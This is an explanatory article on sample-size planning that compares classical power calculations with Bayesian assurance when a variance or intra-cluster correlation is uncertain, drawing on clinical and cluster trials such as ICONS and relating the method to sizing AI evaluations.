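# Bayesian assurance and classical power: choosing the size of an AI evaluation when its variance is uncertain

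## What does a power calculation need to know, and which part is usually a guess?

Researchers use a power calculation before a study to decide how much data to collect, such as the number of patients in a clinical trial or the number of questions or tasks in an AI evaluation. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but one input, the variance of the outcome, is hard to supply. Planners usually guess it because the data do not exist yet.

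A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems. An item is one question, task or scenario in an evaluation, and an attempt is one run of a model on one item. Evaluators often make several attempts at each item because a model's answers can change from run to run, even with the setting that controls randomness set to zero. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to use power analysis where possible to choose the number of items. This guidance does not cover red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries and search for inputs that make a system do something it should not.

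### The arithmetic

Suppose a trial gives half its patients a drug meant to lower blood pressure and the other half a placebo. The null hypothesis is the default claim that the trial is designed to challenge, in this case that the drug makes no difference to average blood pressure. Even if that claim is true, the two halves (the "arms" of the trial) will differ a little by luck, so the researchers decide in advance how often they are willing to mistake luck for an effect. This rate is called the significance level and is conventionally 5%. A "two-sided" test counts a difference in either direction.

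Power is the probability that the study rejects the null hypothesis, given one assumed effect and one assumed set of variances. Studies typically aim for 80% or 90% power, according to *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018). The assumed effect is normally the target difference, which is the smallest difference worth detecting. Trialists call this the minimal clinically important difference. It should matter to patients, doctors, regulators or funders, but Cook and colleagues acknowledge that in many trials it seems to be based on convenience or the research budget. Some planners instead use the effect they expect. *A Review of Bayesian Perspectives on Sample Size Derivation for Confirmatory Trials* (Kunzmann, Grayling and colleagues, 2021) explains that an expected effect is an uncertain prediction, whereas planners can treat the smallest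 difference worth detecting as fixed because it is a judgement about what matters.

For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the required number of units is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the target difference and V is the variance per unit. Variance measures spread: it is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. V here is the figure which, divided by n, gives the variance of the estimated difference.

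The two constants come from the normal curve. The estimated difference has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(V/n). The test rejects the null hypothesis when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens about 5% of the time when the true difference is zero. If the true difference is δ, 80% of estimates are higher than 0.84 standard errors below δ. For those estimates to exceed the 1.96 threshold, δ has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

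Suppose the target difference is 5 points of blood pressure and the standard deviation among patients is 10, so one patient's outcome has a variance of 100. With n patients in each arm, V is twice that, 200, because both arms contribute chance error. The formula gives n = 7.84 × 200 / 25, or 63 after rounding up. If the standard deviation is really about 14, V doubles to 400 and n doubles to 126. A trial with only 63 patients per arm would then have about 51% power.

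The planner chooses the significance level, the power and the target difference, but not V. V is a nuisance parameter, a quantity that affects the required sample size but is not the object of study.

The guessed standard deviation can be far too low. *Sample Size Calculation* (Tavernier and Giraudeau, 2015) describes a comparison of two low-fat diets whose planners assumed a standard deviation of 0.52 for cholesterol and chose 60 patients per group. The standard deviation in the data was 0.78, which is 50% higher and makes the variance 2.25 times as large. As a result, the trial had 45% power to detect its target difference instead of 80%, and would have needed 142 patients per group.

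To see how common this is, Tavernier and Giraudeau measured the gaps between assumed and observed values in published trials, then simulated 10,000 trials that aimed for 80% power and had errors of the same size. Among trials with a continuous outcome, 23% had a true power below 60%, and another 41% had a true power above 90%, which means they recruited more patients than they needed. No trial with a yes-or-no outcome had a true power below 60%. This is probably partly because a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25 and changes little when p is near a half.

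The figures for continuous outcomes come from only 21 standard deviations, which planners guessed about right on average. In an earlier review by Vickers, which Tavernier and Giraudeau cite, the observed standard deviation exceeded the assumed one in 80% of trials. The two reviews differ on whether planners tend to assume too small a standard deviation, but both show large errors.

### Patients who share a hospital

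The formula so far assumes that patients' outcomes are independent of one another, but often they are not. Patients in the same hospital share doctors, routines and a neighbourhood, so their outcomes tend to be more alike than those of patients from different hospitals. Such a group is called a cluster. Clusters matter most in trials that assign whole hospitals to one treatment or the other. Researchers do this when, for instance, the treatment is a way of organising care that a hospital cannot offer to only half its patients.

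The intra-cluster correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ICC = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance)

Say that blood pressure has a total variance of 100, of which 5 lies between hospitals and 95 between patients of the same hospital. The ICC is 0.05, which sounds negligible. Now average 20 patients from one hospital. Had they been unrelated, the variance of their average would be 100/20 = 5. In fact it is 5 + 95/20 = 9.75, because averaging over patients dilutes the differences between patients but leaves the hospital's own departure from the norm untouched. The ratio of the two, 1.95, is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. For clusters of equal size m it is

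design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

and here 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Since n is proportional to the variance, the sample has to grow by the same factor. Lewis and Julious (2021), in *Sample sizes for cluster-randomised trials with continuous outcomes*, give the case of a trial that would need 100 patients per arm if they were unrelated. In clusters of 20 it needs 138 with an ICC of 0.02, and 195 with an ICC of 0.05.

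Recruiting more patients at the same hospitals is a poor solution. Increasing the number per hospital from 20 to 200 lowers the variance of a hospital's average from 9.75 to about 5.5, and no number of patients would lower it below 5. Only adding hospitals reduces the effect of that remaining variance on the overall estimate.

AI evaluations have layers of variance too, and two tests with the same average score can split their variance between those layers quite differently. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of questions, one of word problems about small tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. The models' results were more consistent on any single table question than on a single logic question, but the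 table questions differed more from each other.

### Why a pilot study helps so little

The standard advice for an unknown variance is to estimate it from earlier studies or a pilot, a small trial run before the main one. This works tolerably well for the variance among patients in one hospital, but it mostly fails for the variance between hospitals, because earlier studies and pilots usually include too few hospitals.

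A pilot with eight hospitals and 20 patients in each has 160 patients but only eight observations of how hospitals differ. A variance estimated from eight normally distributed values has a standard error of about 53% of the true variance, which could plausibly be anywhere from under half the estimate to more than four times it. The same pilot's estimate of the within-hospital variance has a standard error of about 11%.

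That is also optimistic, because a real pilot doesn't measure each hospital's true level exactly. In the blood-pressure example, the hospital averages, each from 20 patients, have a variance of 9.75, and 4.75 of that is noise from individual patients. The analyst has to subtract the noise to estimate the remaining 5, which is the variance between hospitals. In roughly one in six such pilots, the subtraction would leave nothing, and the estimated ICC would be zero.

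Lewis and Julious supposed that a pilot had estimated the ICC at 0.05. They computed the 95% confidence interval around that estimate, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, for pilots of different designs. If the true ICC were 0.05, their main trial would need 50 clusters of 40 people. The last column gives the number of clusters needed if the true ICC were at the top of the interval.

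| Pilot | People in pilot | 95% interval for the ICC | Clusters needed at the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clusters of 20 | 80 | 0 to 0.581 | 400 |
| 4 clusters of 40 | 160 | 0 to 0.514 | 356 |
| 8 clusters of 10 | 80 | 0 to 0.353 | 250 |
| 8 clusters of 20 | 160 | 0 to 0.275 | 200 |

Doubling the number of people in each of four clusters hardly narrows the interval for the ICC. Eight clusters of 10 estimate the ICC more precisely than four clusters of 40, with half as many people. These intervals come from the most conservative of three methods Lewis and Julious tried. The least conservative gives 0 to 0.149 for eight clusters of 20, which is still wide enough to more than double the size of the main trial.

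A planner can expect to have pilot data from about eight clusters. Simpson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial*, reviewed 170 pilots published from 2010 to 2020 and found a median of four clusters per arm, or eight in all. The median barely changed over the decade and was no higher in pilots that set out to estimate the ICC. Simulations in *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2015) suggest that unless a pilot is large in both clusters and people, the sample size it implies for the main trial is very imprecise and tends to be too small. Williamson, Tishkovskaya and Wilson (2023), in *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance*, report that the feasibility study for ICONS, a trial of incontinence care in British stroke units, gave an ICC estimate too imprecise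 to rely on alone.

Planners therefore often take the value from an earlier study. Sarkodie, Wason and Grayling (2022), in *A hybrid approach to comparing parallel-group and stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials*, checked how the planners of 33 British cluster trials had justified the intracluster correlation (ICC) they assumed. Nearly half used a value from a previous study in a similar setting, 29% picked a value they called conservative, 12% used a pilot and 12% gave no reason. The assumed values ranged from 0.002 to 0.5. A few reported power at several ICC values, but none used an interval or a distribution to allow for the uncertainty.

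The review *Inadequate reporting of sample size calculations in cluster randomised trials* covered 166 trials, of which only 20 published both an assumed and an observed ICC. In most of those 20, the assumed ICC was higher, so the planners had erred on the side of too many patients. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that cluster trials are generally too small, although these 20 may well have been planned more carefully than the rest.

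### A distribution in place of a number

A prior distribution describes what a planner believes about an unknown quantity before the data come in. It weights each possible value by how plausible it seems. For an ICC, a planner might put most of the weight between 0.01 and 0.1, with a thin tail up to 0.3, instead of making a single guess of 0.05. The weights can come from past studies, expert judgement, or both, and they can be wrong.

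In the planning methods that Sarkodie and colleagues describe, researchers use the prior only to choose the size of the study, then analyse the results with an ordinary significance test. They don't update the prior with the data, as they would in a Bayesian analysis. A prior used this way is called a design prior, and a study that combines it with an ordinary test has a hybrid design.

Assurance is power averaged over such a prior, so variances the planner thinks likely count for more than those they think unlikely. It is unrelated to "AI assurance" in AI governance, which means showing that a system can be trusted, often through an audit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures.

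## How does assurance average power over an uncertain variance?

The sample-size formula also works in reverse. With n units, a target difference δ and a variance per unit V, the power of a two-sided 5% test is

power = Φ(δ√n / √V − 1.96)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The fraction δ√n/√V is the target difference measured in standard errors; when it equals 2.8, power is Φ(0.84), or 80%. (The formula leaves out the tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.)

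Assurance averages this power over the design prior for V. For a study with n units it is

A(n) = ∫ P(n | V) π(V) dV

P(n | V) is the power at a given V, π(V) is the prior density, and the integral is a weighted sum over all values of V. If the prior puts all its weight on one value, the sum has one term and assurance equals ordinary power. *A Unifying Bayesian Approach for Sample Size Determination* (2021) derives the classical sample size this way, as the limit in which the planner is certain.

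### A prior with three values

With only three possible variances, the integral becomes a sum. This example is an original calculation with invented inputs. An evaluator wants to detect a difference of 0.03, such as three percentage points of accuracy between two models. The evaluator's best guess for V is 1/9, with a probability of 50%. Half that value, 1/18, and double it, 2/9, each have a probability of 25%.

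Plugging in 1/9 gives 969 units for 80% power. At that size, power is 98% if V is 1/18 and 51% if V is 2/9, so

A(969) = 0.25 × 98% + 0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 51% ≈ 77%

The low variance raises power by 18 percentage points, and the high variance lowers it by 29. The decrease is larger because power that starts at 80% can rise by at most 20 points but can fall by much more.

| Units (approximate) | Power if V = 1/18 | Power if V = 1/9 | Power if V = 2/9 | Assurance |
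|---|---|---|---|---|
| 969 | 98% | 80% | 51% | 77% |
| 1,060 | 99% | 83% | 55% | 80% |
| 1,297 | over 99% | 90% | 63% | 86% |
| 1,563 | over 99% | 94% | 71% | 90% |

Raising assurance to 80% takes about 1,060 units, 9% more than the plug-in calculation gives. Raising it to 90% takes about 1,563 units, 20% more than the roughly 1,297 needed for 90% power at V = 1/9.

Average power does not show how low the power could be. With 1,060 units, the evaluator has a one-in-four chance of running a study with only about 55% power. Sizing the study for V = 2/9 would protect against that case but require 1,938 units. Kunzmann and colleagues found the same problem in a survival trial with an uncertain treatment effect. With 2,588 patients, the average power was 80%, but there was roughly a one-in-five chance that the true power was below 50%. They advise planners to plot the whole distribution of power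 before choosing a sample size.

### Computing assurance by simulation

A realistic prior covers a continuous range and often several unknowns at once, so planners usually replace the integral with an average over random draws, known as a Monte Carlo estimate. Williamson and colleagues use this procedure when the target difference is fixed:

1. Choose the target difference, the significance level and a candidate sample size.
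2. Draw one value of each nuisance parameter from the design prior.
3. Compute the study's power at those values with the ordinary formula.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (they use 10,000 draws) and average the powers. The average is the estimated assurance.
5. Try other sample sizes and take the smallest one whose assurance reaches the target.

It helps to reuse the same draws for every sample size, since fresh draws can make a larger study look slightly worse by chance.

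In a cluster trial, step 2 draws the total standard deviation σ, the ICC, and ν, which measures how unequal the clusters are (the standard deviation of cluster size divided by the mean size). With C clusters of average size m, split evenly between two arms, the estimated difference has variance

4σ² × [1 + ((ν² + 1)m − 1) × ICC] / (Cm)

When all clusters are the same size, ν is zero and the bracketed term is the standard design effect. Williamson and colleagues warn against drawing σ and the ICC independently, because both depend on the between-cluster and within-cluster variances. One solution is to draw those two variances and calculate σ and the ICC from them.

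*From statistical power to statistical assurance*, by Chen and Ho, describes a longer procedure for analyses that have no formula for power, taken from O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell. The planner draws the parameters, simulates a complete data set from them, runs the planned test and records whether it rejects the null hypothesis. The share of rejections estimates the assurance. This needs more repetitions than averaging computed powers, because each simulated study records only whether the test rejected. In the three-value example with 1,060 units, 10,000 simulated studies would estimate assurance with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.16 for 10,000 computed powers.

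Simulation can also account for the analyst's uncertainty about the variance, which the simple formula leaves out. The analyst has to estimate the variance from the data and use a t-test, which has a slightly stricter threshold than 1.96. Chen and Ho therefore draw a true variance from the prior and then draw an estimate that an analyst might obtain. The stricter threshold matters more in a trial with a dozen clusters than with hundreds of independent units, where it has little effect and nearly all the loss comes from the planner's ignorance of V.

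Assurance usually takes little time to compute, but it takes longer when each combination of parameter values needs its own batch of simulated data sets and each data set needs a slow Bayesian analysis. Golchi and Hagar (2025), in *Bayesian Design of Experiments in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, reduce the work by simulating at only a few dozen well-spaced combinations. They train a regression model to predict the variance of the estimate at other combinations, then calculate the power from a normal approximation. In their redesign of an mpox drug trial, the largest error they found in the power was under four percentage points.

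### How the method began

Statisticians developed assurance mainly to account for uncertainty about the treatment effect. A power calculation gives the chance that a trial succeeds if the drug works as well as the planners assume, but a sponsor deciding whether to pay for the trial also wants to know how likely the drug is to work that well.

Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar trace the early work in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (1994). In 1982 Crook and Good proposed averaging power over a prior and called the result the "strength" of a study. In 1986 Spiegelhalter and Freedman worked through a detailed example with a prior based on the opinions of a group of urological surgeons. Much the same idea has also been called "predictive power" and "expected power".

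O'Hagan and Stevens (2001) introduced the word "assurance" in *Bayesian Assessment of Sample Size for Clinical Trials of Cost-Effectiveness*. Their trials had to show that a treatment was worth its price, and planners often know much less about costs than about medical benefits. In *Assurance in clinical trial design*, O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell (2005) extended the method to two-sided tests, to trials meant to show that two treatments are equivalent, and to priors without a convenient mathematical form. They argued that planners should often choose the sample size to reach a desired assurance instead of a desired power. Alhussain and Oakley (2020) report in *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline has since used assurance on a large scale.

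A trial of CHART, an intensive schedule of radiotherapy, shows how much power and assurance can differ. Its planners assumed that CHART would raise two-year disease-free survival from 45% to 60%, which gave the trial 90% power. When Spiegelhalter and colleagues averaged over a prior for the effect, the chance of a significant result in favour of CHART was 62%. There was also a 21% chance of a significant result in favour of the standard treatment, which the original power calculation left out because it assumed that CHART was better.

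### The ceiling on assurance when the effect is uncertain

A larger sample can bring power as close to 100% as the planner likes, but it can't do this for assurance if the treatment may not work.

Suppose the prior for the effect is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the trial will estimate the effect with standard error τ. Seen from before the trial, the future estimate has mean μ and variance τ² + s², since it combines chance error with uncertainty about the truth. The trial succeeds if the estimate exceeds 1.96τ, so

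A = Φ((μ − 1.96τ) / √(τ² + s²))

As the sample grows, τ shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches Φ(μ/s), which is the prior probability that the effect is positive.

Chen and Ho reproduce a calculation by Chuang-Stein with an expected difference of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 7.14 among patients. At those values, 128 patients per arm give 80% power and 172 give 90%. If the prior carries as much information as an earlier trial with 25 patients per arm, the assurance is 63% with 128 patients per arm and 68% with 172. The extra 44 patients per arm therefore add ten points of power but only about four points of assurance, before rounding. Under the formula, assurance with this prior cannot exceed 89%. If the earlier trial had 70 patients per arm, the two assurances would be 69% and 76%, and the limit would be 98%.

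O'Hagan gives a starker example in *Bayesian sample size calculations* (2003), a chapter in an Office of Health Economics collection. A conventional calculation required 762 patients per arm for 70% power, but 70% assurance required 1,048. His prior gave the new treatment a 77.4% chance of being cost-effective. Planners cannot "beat the prior", as Ren and Oakley write in *Assurance calculations for planning clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2013), so no number of patients could have given 80% assurance.

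Assurance can be lower than power even when the prior is more optimistic than the power calculation. In an arthritis example that Chen and Ho take from O'Hagan and colleagues, 20% of patients respond to the old drug, and the trial has 78% power if 30% respond to the new one. The prior for the new drug has a mean response rate of about 35%, but the assurance is only 63%. The prior is wide and includes a 15% chance that the drug is largely ineffective, and the higher power at high response rates can't make up for the low power when the new drug is no better than the old.

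The ceiling applies to significant results in the hoped-for direction. If a significant result in either direction counts as a success, a large enough trial will nearly always succeed, unless the prior gives some probability to an effect of exactly zero. The CHART trial would have had an 83% chance of success on that definition. Ren and Oakley avoid this by requiring the data to favour the new treatment. Even then, the ceiling is approximate in a finite trial, because a treatment with no benefit occasionally produces a significant result by chance.

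### Assurance, probability of success and expected power

Those lucky results are the basis of an objection. Assurance, as O'Hagan and colleagues define it, is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, whatever the true effect. It therefore counts a false positive as a success. Kunzmann and colleagues find this at least strange in a field that puts so much effort into preventing false positives, and they separate three quantities that other papers often confuse:

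- Assurance is the probability that the trial rejects the null hypothesis.
- Probability of success is the probability that the trial rejects the null hypothesis and the effect is large enough to matter.
- Expected power is the probability that the trial rejects the null hypothesis, given that the effect is large enough to matter.

The last two are linked by a simple product:

probability of success = expected power × prior probability of an effect that matters

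If the prior probability of a worthwhile effect is 51%, a trial with 80% expected power has a 41% probability of success. Raising the probability of success to 50% would take expected power above 98%, so the sponsor would be paying for a trial almost certain to detect an effect that has only about an even chance of existing. Kunzmann and colleagues conclude that the usual 80% and 90% targets make sense for expected power but are not generally meaningful for probability of success.

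One reply to the objection about false positives is that counting them rarely makes much difference to the assurance. A test at the two-sided 5% level wrongly favours a useless treatment at most 2.5% of the time. In O'Hagan's example, where the prior gives a 22.6% chance that the treatment isn't cost-effective, false positives could add at most 0.6 percentage points to the assurance. The difference can be much larger if only effects well above zero matter, because a large trial will often detect real effects that are too small to matter.

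Ren and Oakley also defend the definition itself, pointing out that someone outside the calculation, such as a regulator, decides what counts as success, and assurance is only the probability of that outcome. A company that can sell a drug after any significant result may well want the plain probability of rejection. A regulator, or a company afraid of having to withdraw the drug later, has reason to prefer probability of success.

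### Keeping the target difference fixed

The objection about false positives no longer applies if the planner fixes the effect at the target difference and puts a prior only on the nuisance parameters, as in the three-value example. Every rejection in the calculation is then correct, because the assumed effect is real and worth detecting. Williamson and colleagues recommend this approach for cluster trials.

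The ceiling on assurance also disappears. For any particular variance, power approaches 100% as the planner adds independent units, and so does its average over the variances in the prior. If the planner of a cluster trial adds patients but no hospitals, assurance levels off below 100%, because patients in the same hospital are not independent.

The terminology is unsettled. Williamson and colleagues call this average assurance, whereas Sarkodie and colleagues call a similar one expected power. Golchi and Hagar refer to power integrated over the nuisance parameters, and reserve "Bayesian assurance" for an average that also includes the effect. Because their integrated power leaves the effect out of the average, they can plot it for every possible effect, and a planner can see how it changes if the true difference is larger or smaller than the target.

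When the effect is fixed, an assurance of 80% means that the study would have an 80% chance of a positive result if the true difference were exactly the target. It is not the overall chance of a positive result. O'Hagan objected to this kind of conditioning in 2003, asking why anyone would base a sample size on an effect they don't believe in. The objection is a good one when the assumed effect is a prediction, but it has less force against a target difference, because a target is a judgement about what matters and any larger difference will be easier to detect.

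The variance deserves as much care as the effect because, as Alhussain and Oakley note, power in a simple trial with equal arms depends on the effect and the standard deviation only through their ratio. A standard deviation 25% above its assumed value lowers power as much as a true effect 20% below its assumed value. They make an exception for a treatment that doesn't work at all, where only the effect matters because no variance could make the trial succeed.

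*Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* (2025) cautions that equal values of power and assurance are not equivalent, because the two have different interpretations. The 80% or 90% that a funder expects for power therefore does not carry over directly to either kind of assurance. With a prior on the effect, 80% assurance may be impossible to reach. It is always attainable with a fixed target difference, but may be a stricter or looser requirement than 80% power, depending on which variance the planner would otherwise have used to calculate power.

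### When assurance asks for a larger sample

In the three-value example, assurance required more units than power computed at V = 1/9, the median of the prior. The prior's mean is higher, at 1/8, because doubling 1/9 adds twice as much as halving it subtracts. Power computed at the mean would require about 1,090 units for an 80% target, slightly more than the 1,060 that assurance requires.

The reason lies in the shape of the power curve. Write u for δ√n/√V and z for 1.96, so that power is Φ(u − z). Differentiating twice with respect to V gives

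φ(u − z) × u / (4V²) × [3 − u(u − z)]

where φ is the height of the normal curve. Everything outside the square bracket is positive, so the bracket decides which way the curve bends. If u(u − z) is below 3, the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards like the inside of a bowl. This happens when u is below about 2.97, which corresponds to a power below about 84%.

By Jensen's inequality, the average height of a convex curve is greater than its height at the average. Power is convex in the variance where it is below 84%, so if it stays below 84% across the prior, assurance is higher than power at the mean variance and reaches a given target with fewer units. If power stays above 84%, the curve is concave and assurance needs more units. The three-value prior is wide enough to put power on both sides of 84%, so the inequality alone can't show which method needs more units, but the calculated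 sizes follow the same pattern. For a 90% target, power at the mean variance needs about 1,460 units and assurance about 1,563.

However, a planner's single guess is probably closer to the median than to the mean. Priors for variances and ICCs tend to have a long upper tail, as the one for the ICONS trial did, which pulls the mean above what most people would call a typical value. To compare assurance with power at the median, we can use the logarithm of V, on which halving and doubling are steps of equal size. The bracket then becomes 1 − u(u − z), and the curvature changes sign at about 66% power. For a prior that is symmetric on this scale and not too wide, assurance at the usual targets of 80% and 90% will therefore require more units than power at the median.

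How many more units are needed depends on the width of the prior. Suppose the evaluator in the example had a narrower prior, in which V was 20% below 1/9, equal to 1/9, or 25% above it, with the same probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. A study of 969 units would then have an assurance of 79.7%, and about ten more units would raise it to 80%.

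## What did assurance change in trials with a poorly known variance?

Statisticians have mostly tested assurance by taking a trial already planned with a power calculation, putting priors on the unknown quantities and working out a new sample size. This shows how much the two methods' sample sizes differ and why. None of these studies follows trials planned with assurance to their results, so they can't show that such trials turn out better.

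### Redesigning a trial of incontinence care after stroke

The most detailed redesign is of ICONS, the British trial of incontinence care. Its planners wanted to assign whole stroke units to either usual care or a programme based on bladder training and prompted trips to the toilet. The outcome was an incontinence severity score after three months. They wanted 80% power to detect a difference of 2.52 points, assumed a standard deviation of 8.32, and thought they could recruit between 40 and 50 stroke units.

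The ICC was hard to estimate because the feasibility trial, reported in *Identifying continence options after stroke (ICONS)*, had recruited 413 patients but only 12 stroke services, split between three arms. The planners combined ICC estimates from 16 earlier trials, giving more weight to those that eight experts considered relevant. The resulting distribution had a median of 0.0296 and a 95% interval from 0.00131 to 0.330, so the top of the interval was about 250 times the bottom.

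The planners then put only the median of the distribution into an ordinary power calculation. Williamson and colleagues instead used the whole distribution as a design prior. They kept the target difference fixed and calculated how many patients were needed for 80% assurance, first with a prior on the ICC alone, then with added priors on the standard deviation and the variation in cluster size.

| Method | 30 stroke units | 40 stroke units | 50 stroke units |
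|---|---|---|---|
| Power at the prior's median ICC | 570 | 480 | 450 |
| Assurance, prior on the ICC only | 900 | 680 | 550 |
| Assurance, priors on all three nuisance parameters | 1,050 | 720 | 600 |
| Power at the plain median of past ICC estimates | 1,110 | 720 | 600 |
| Power at the upper quartile of all three priors | over 3,000 | 2,280 | 1,150 |

With 40 units, allowing for uncertainty about the ICC adds 200 patients, or 42%. The other two priors, which are much narrower, add only 40 more. The standard deviation, for example, is centred on 8.32 and very likely to lie between 5 and 11. With 18 patients per unit, moving the ICC from the bottom of its 95% interval to the top multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by nearly eight. Moving the standard deviation across its own 95% interval multiplies it by about 2.6.

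When Williamson and colleagues raised the variation in cluster size from zero to one, assurance fell noticeably at any given sample size. Uncertainty about that variation had little effect here, though, because the feasibility trial had given a usable estimate of it.

Assurance does not always change the sample size, as the fourth row of the table shows. Many planners would have taken the median of the 34 available ICC estimates without asking experts which were relevant. With 40 or 50 units, this gives exactly the same sample sizes as assurance with all three priors. The match is a coincidence. The published sizes imply that the plain median was about 0.05, which was far enough above the weighted median to make up for ignoring the uncertainty. If the less relevant studies had reported lower ICCs, the plain median would have given a smaller trial, and the planners could not have detected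 the problem from the calculation.

The last row shows the trial sizes required when every nuisance parameter is cautiously set at its upper quartile, a value it has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. This more than triples the size of the 40-unit trial compared with assurance. The published sizes imply an upper-quartile ICC of about 0.065. With only 30 units, no number of patients would then give 80% power.

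### What the extra patients buy

Assurance raised the sample size of the 40-unit trial from 480 patients to 720. The table below shows how the additional 240 patients would change the trial's power at different true values of the ICC. The powers were calculated for this report with Williamson and colleagues' formula, using a standard deviation of 8.32 and the cluster-size variation of 0.49 seen in the feasibility trial.

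| True ICC | Power with 480 patients | Power with 720 patients | Limit with 40 units of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00131 | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.0296 | 80% | 89% | over 99% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 63% | 78% |
| 0.33 | 29% | 30% | 32% |

The extra patients help most where the trial already had reasonable power. They add nine percentage points of power if the ICC is 0.0296, but only one if it is 0.33. At an ICC of 0.33, even an unlimited number of patients would leave the trial with about 32% power (38% if all the units were the same size). Once the ICC is above roughly 0.094, 40 units cannot provide 80% power, however many patients are added.

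So the larger trial reaches an average power of 80% mainly by doing better in the favourable cases, and it remains weak in the unfavourable ones. Only more stroke units would protect against a high ICC, so telling a planner that assurance makes a design "robust" could mislead them. At an ICC of 0.1, a trial with 50 units of 12 patients each would have 67% power, more than one with 40 units of 18 patients each, and would need 120 fewer patients. Guarding fully against an ICC of 0.33 would take about 160 units of 12 patients, several times what the planners thought they could recruit.

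### How much depends on the prior

Williamson and colleagues also tested different priors by changing the experts' weights and by rebuilding the ICC distribution from only the 12, eight or four most relevant studies. These are the results for 40 stroke units, with priors on all three nuisance parameters in the assurance calculation.

| Basis of the ICC prior | Patients by power at the median | Patients by assurance |
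|---|---|---|
| All 16 studies, original weights | 480 | 720 |
| All 16 studies, experts weighted equally | 520 | 760 |
| All 16 studies, experts weighted by rank | 520 | 800 |
| 12 most relevant studies | 480 | 960 |
| 8 most relevant studies | 480 | 920 |
| 4 most relevant studies | 440 | 720 |

The priors from 16 and from 12 studies have almost the same median, so the power calculation gives 480 patients for both. The prior from 12 studies is more spread out and gives high ICCs more weight, which raises the assurance-based size from 720 patients to 960. The prior from the four most relevant studies has a lower median, which reduces the power-based size to 440. But it is also wider, so the assurance-based size is 720, the same as with 16 studies.

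Williamson and colleagues take this as evidence against using the median, since a power calculation that ignores the upper tail can systematically produce trials that are too small. That seems right, but the same figures show a weakness of assurance. The 240 extra patients in the fourth row come from leaving out the four studies that the experts considered least relevant, and a funder could reasonably ask why those studies should decide a quarter of the sample. Planners who use assurance must defend their choice of evidence for the tail of the prior, where evidence is usually scarcest, instead of a single guess at the ICC.

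The choice of prior matters less with more clusters, because each cluster then contributes fewer patients, which reduces the design effect at any given ICC. With 50 stroke units, the assurance-based sample size ranges from 600 to 750 across the six priors, compared with 720 to 960 with 40 units.

### The trial that researchers actually ran

Nobody has tested the redesign, because the main trial, ICONS-II, did not assign whole stroke units to a treatment. *Systematic voiding programme in adults with urinary incontinence following acute stroke* (Watkins, Tishkovskaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trial assigned patients individually, at 18 stroke services. The trial had recruited 157 of its planned 1,024 patients when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted it in March 2020. It never resumed, and 45% of the data on the main outcome were missing.

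The standard deviations in the two arms were 7.4 and 7.8, not far below the 8.32 that the cluster trial's planners had assumed, so the variance did not cause the trial's problems. UCLan, the university that sponsored the trial, blames poor recruitment and retention, and the difficulty of delivering the programme to some patients in a unit but not to others. A cluster trial might have avoided that last problem, but a better prior on the ICC would not have improved recruitment or retention.

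In at least one case, planners have used assurance to design a trial rather than to redesign one as an exercise. *Evaluation of a policy intervention to promote the health and wellbeing* of workers in small and medium-sized businesses is the protocol of a cluster trial whose planners chose the sample size with an "assurance analysis". They used the term differently, to mean the probability that the trial would estimate the effect to within a given degree of certainty. Their analysis was Bayesian and did not involve a significance test, so their sample size is little evidence of how assurance compares with power.

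### When the variance is unknown in both arms

Variances other than the ICC can also dominate a sample size. Alhussain and Oakley work through an invented trial, without clusters, of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The outcome is the fall in C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, and the smallest worthwhile difference is 0.2. If the drug works, the prior for its effect is normal with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.22.

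An imagined expert also judges how much patients vary. Her answers imply a prior for the standard deviation among treated patients, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.24 and 0.8. She gives the control arm the same prior. The two arms have independent variances if the drug works and share one variance if it does nothing.

Alhussain and Oakley calculate assurance for a pessimistic expert, who sees a 50% chance that the drug has no effect, and for an optimistic one, who puts that chance at 10%.

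| Patients per arm | Assurance, 50% chance of no effect | Assurance, 10% chance of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 48% |
| 20 | 36% | 62% |
| 50 | 42% | 74% |
| 100 | 45% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 86% |

Both columns flatten near the prior probability that the drug is beneficial, about 48% in the first and 87% in the second. Alhussain and Oakley divide assurance by that probability to get "scaled assurance", which separates doubts about the drug from doubts about the sample size. A planner can aim for 80% or 90% scaled assurance however likely the drug is to be beneficial.

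On this scale the two experts nearly agree, and both need between 20 and 50 patients per arm to reach 80%. Their disagreement matters a great deal when deciding whether to run the trial, but very little when deciding how large it should be.

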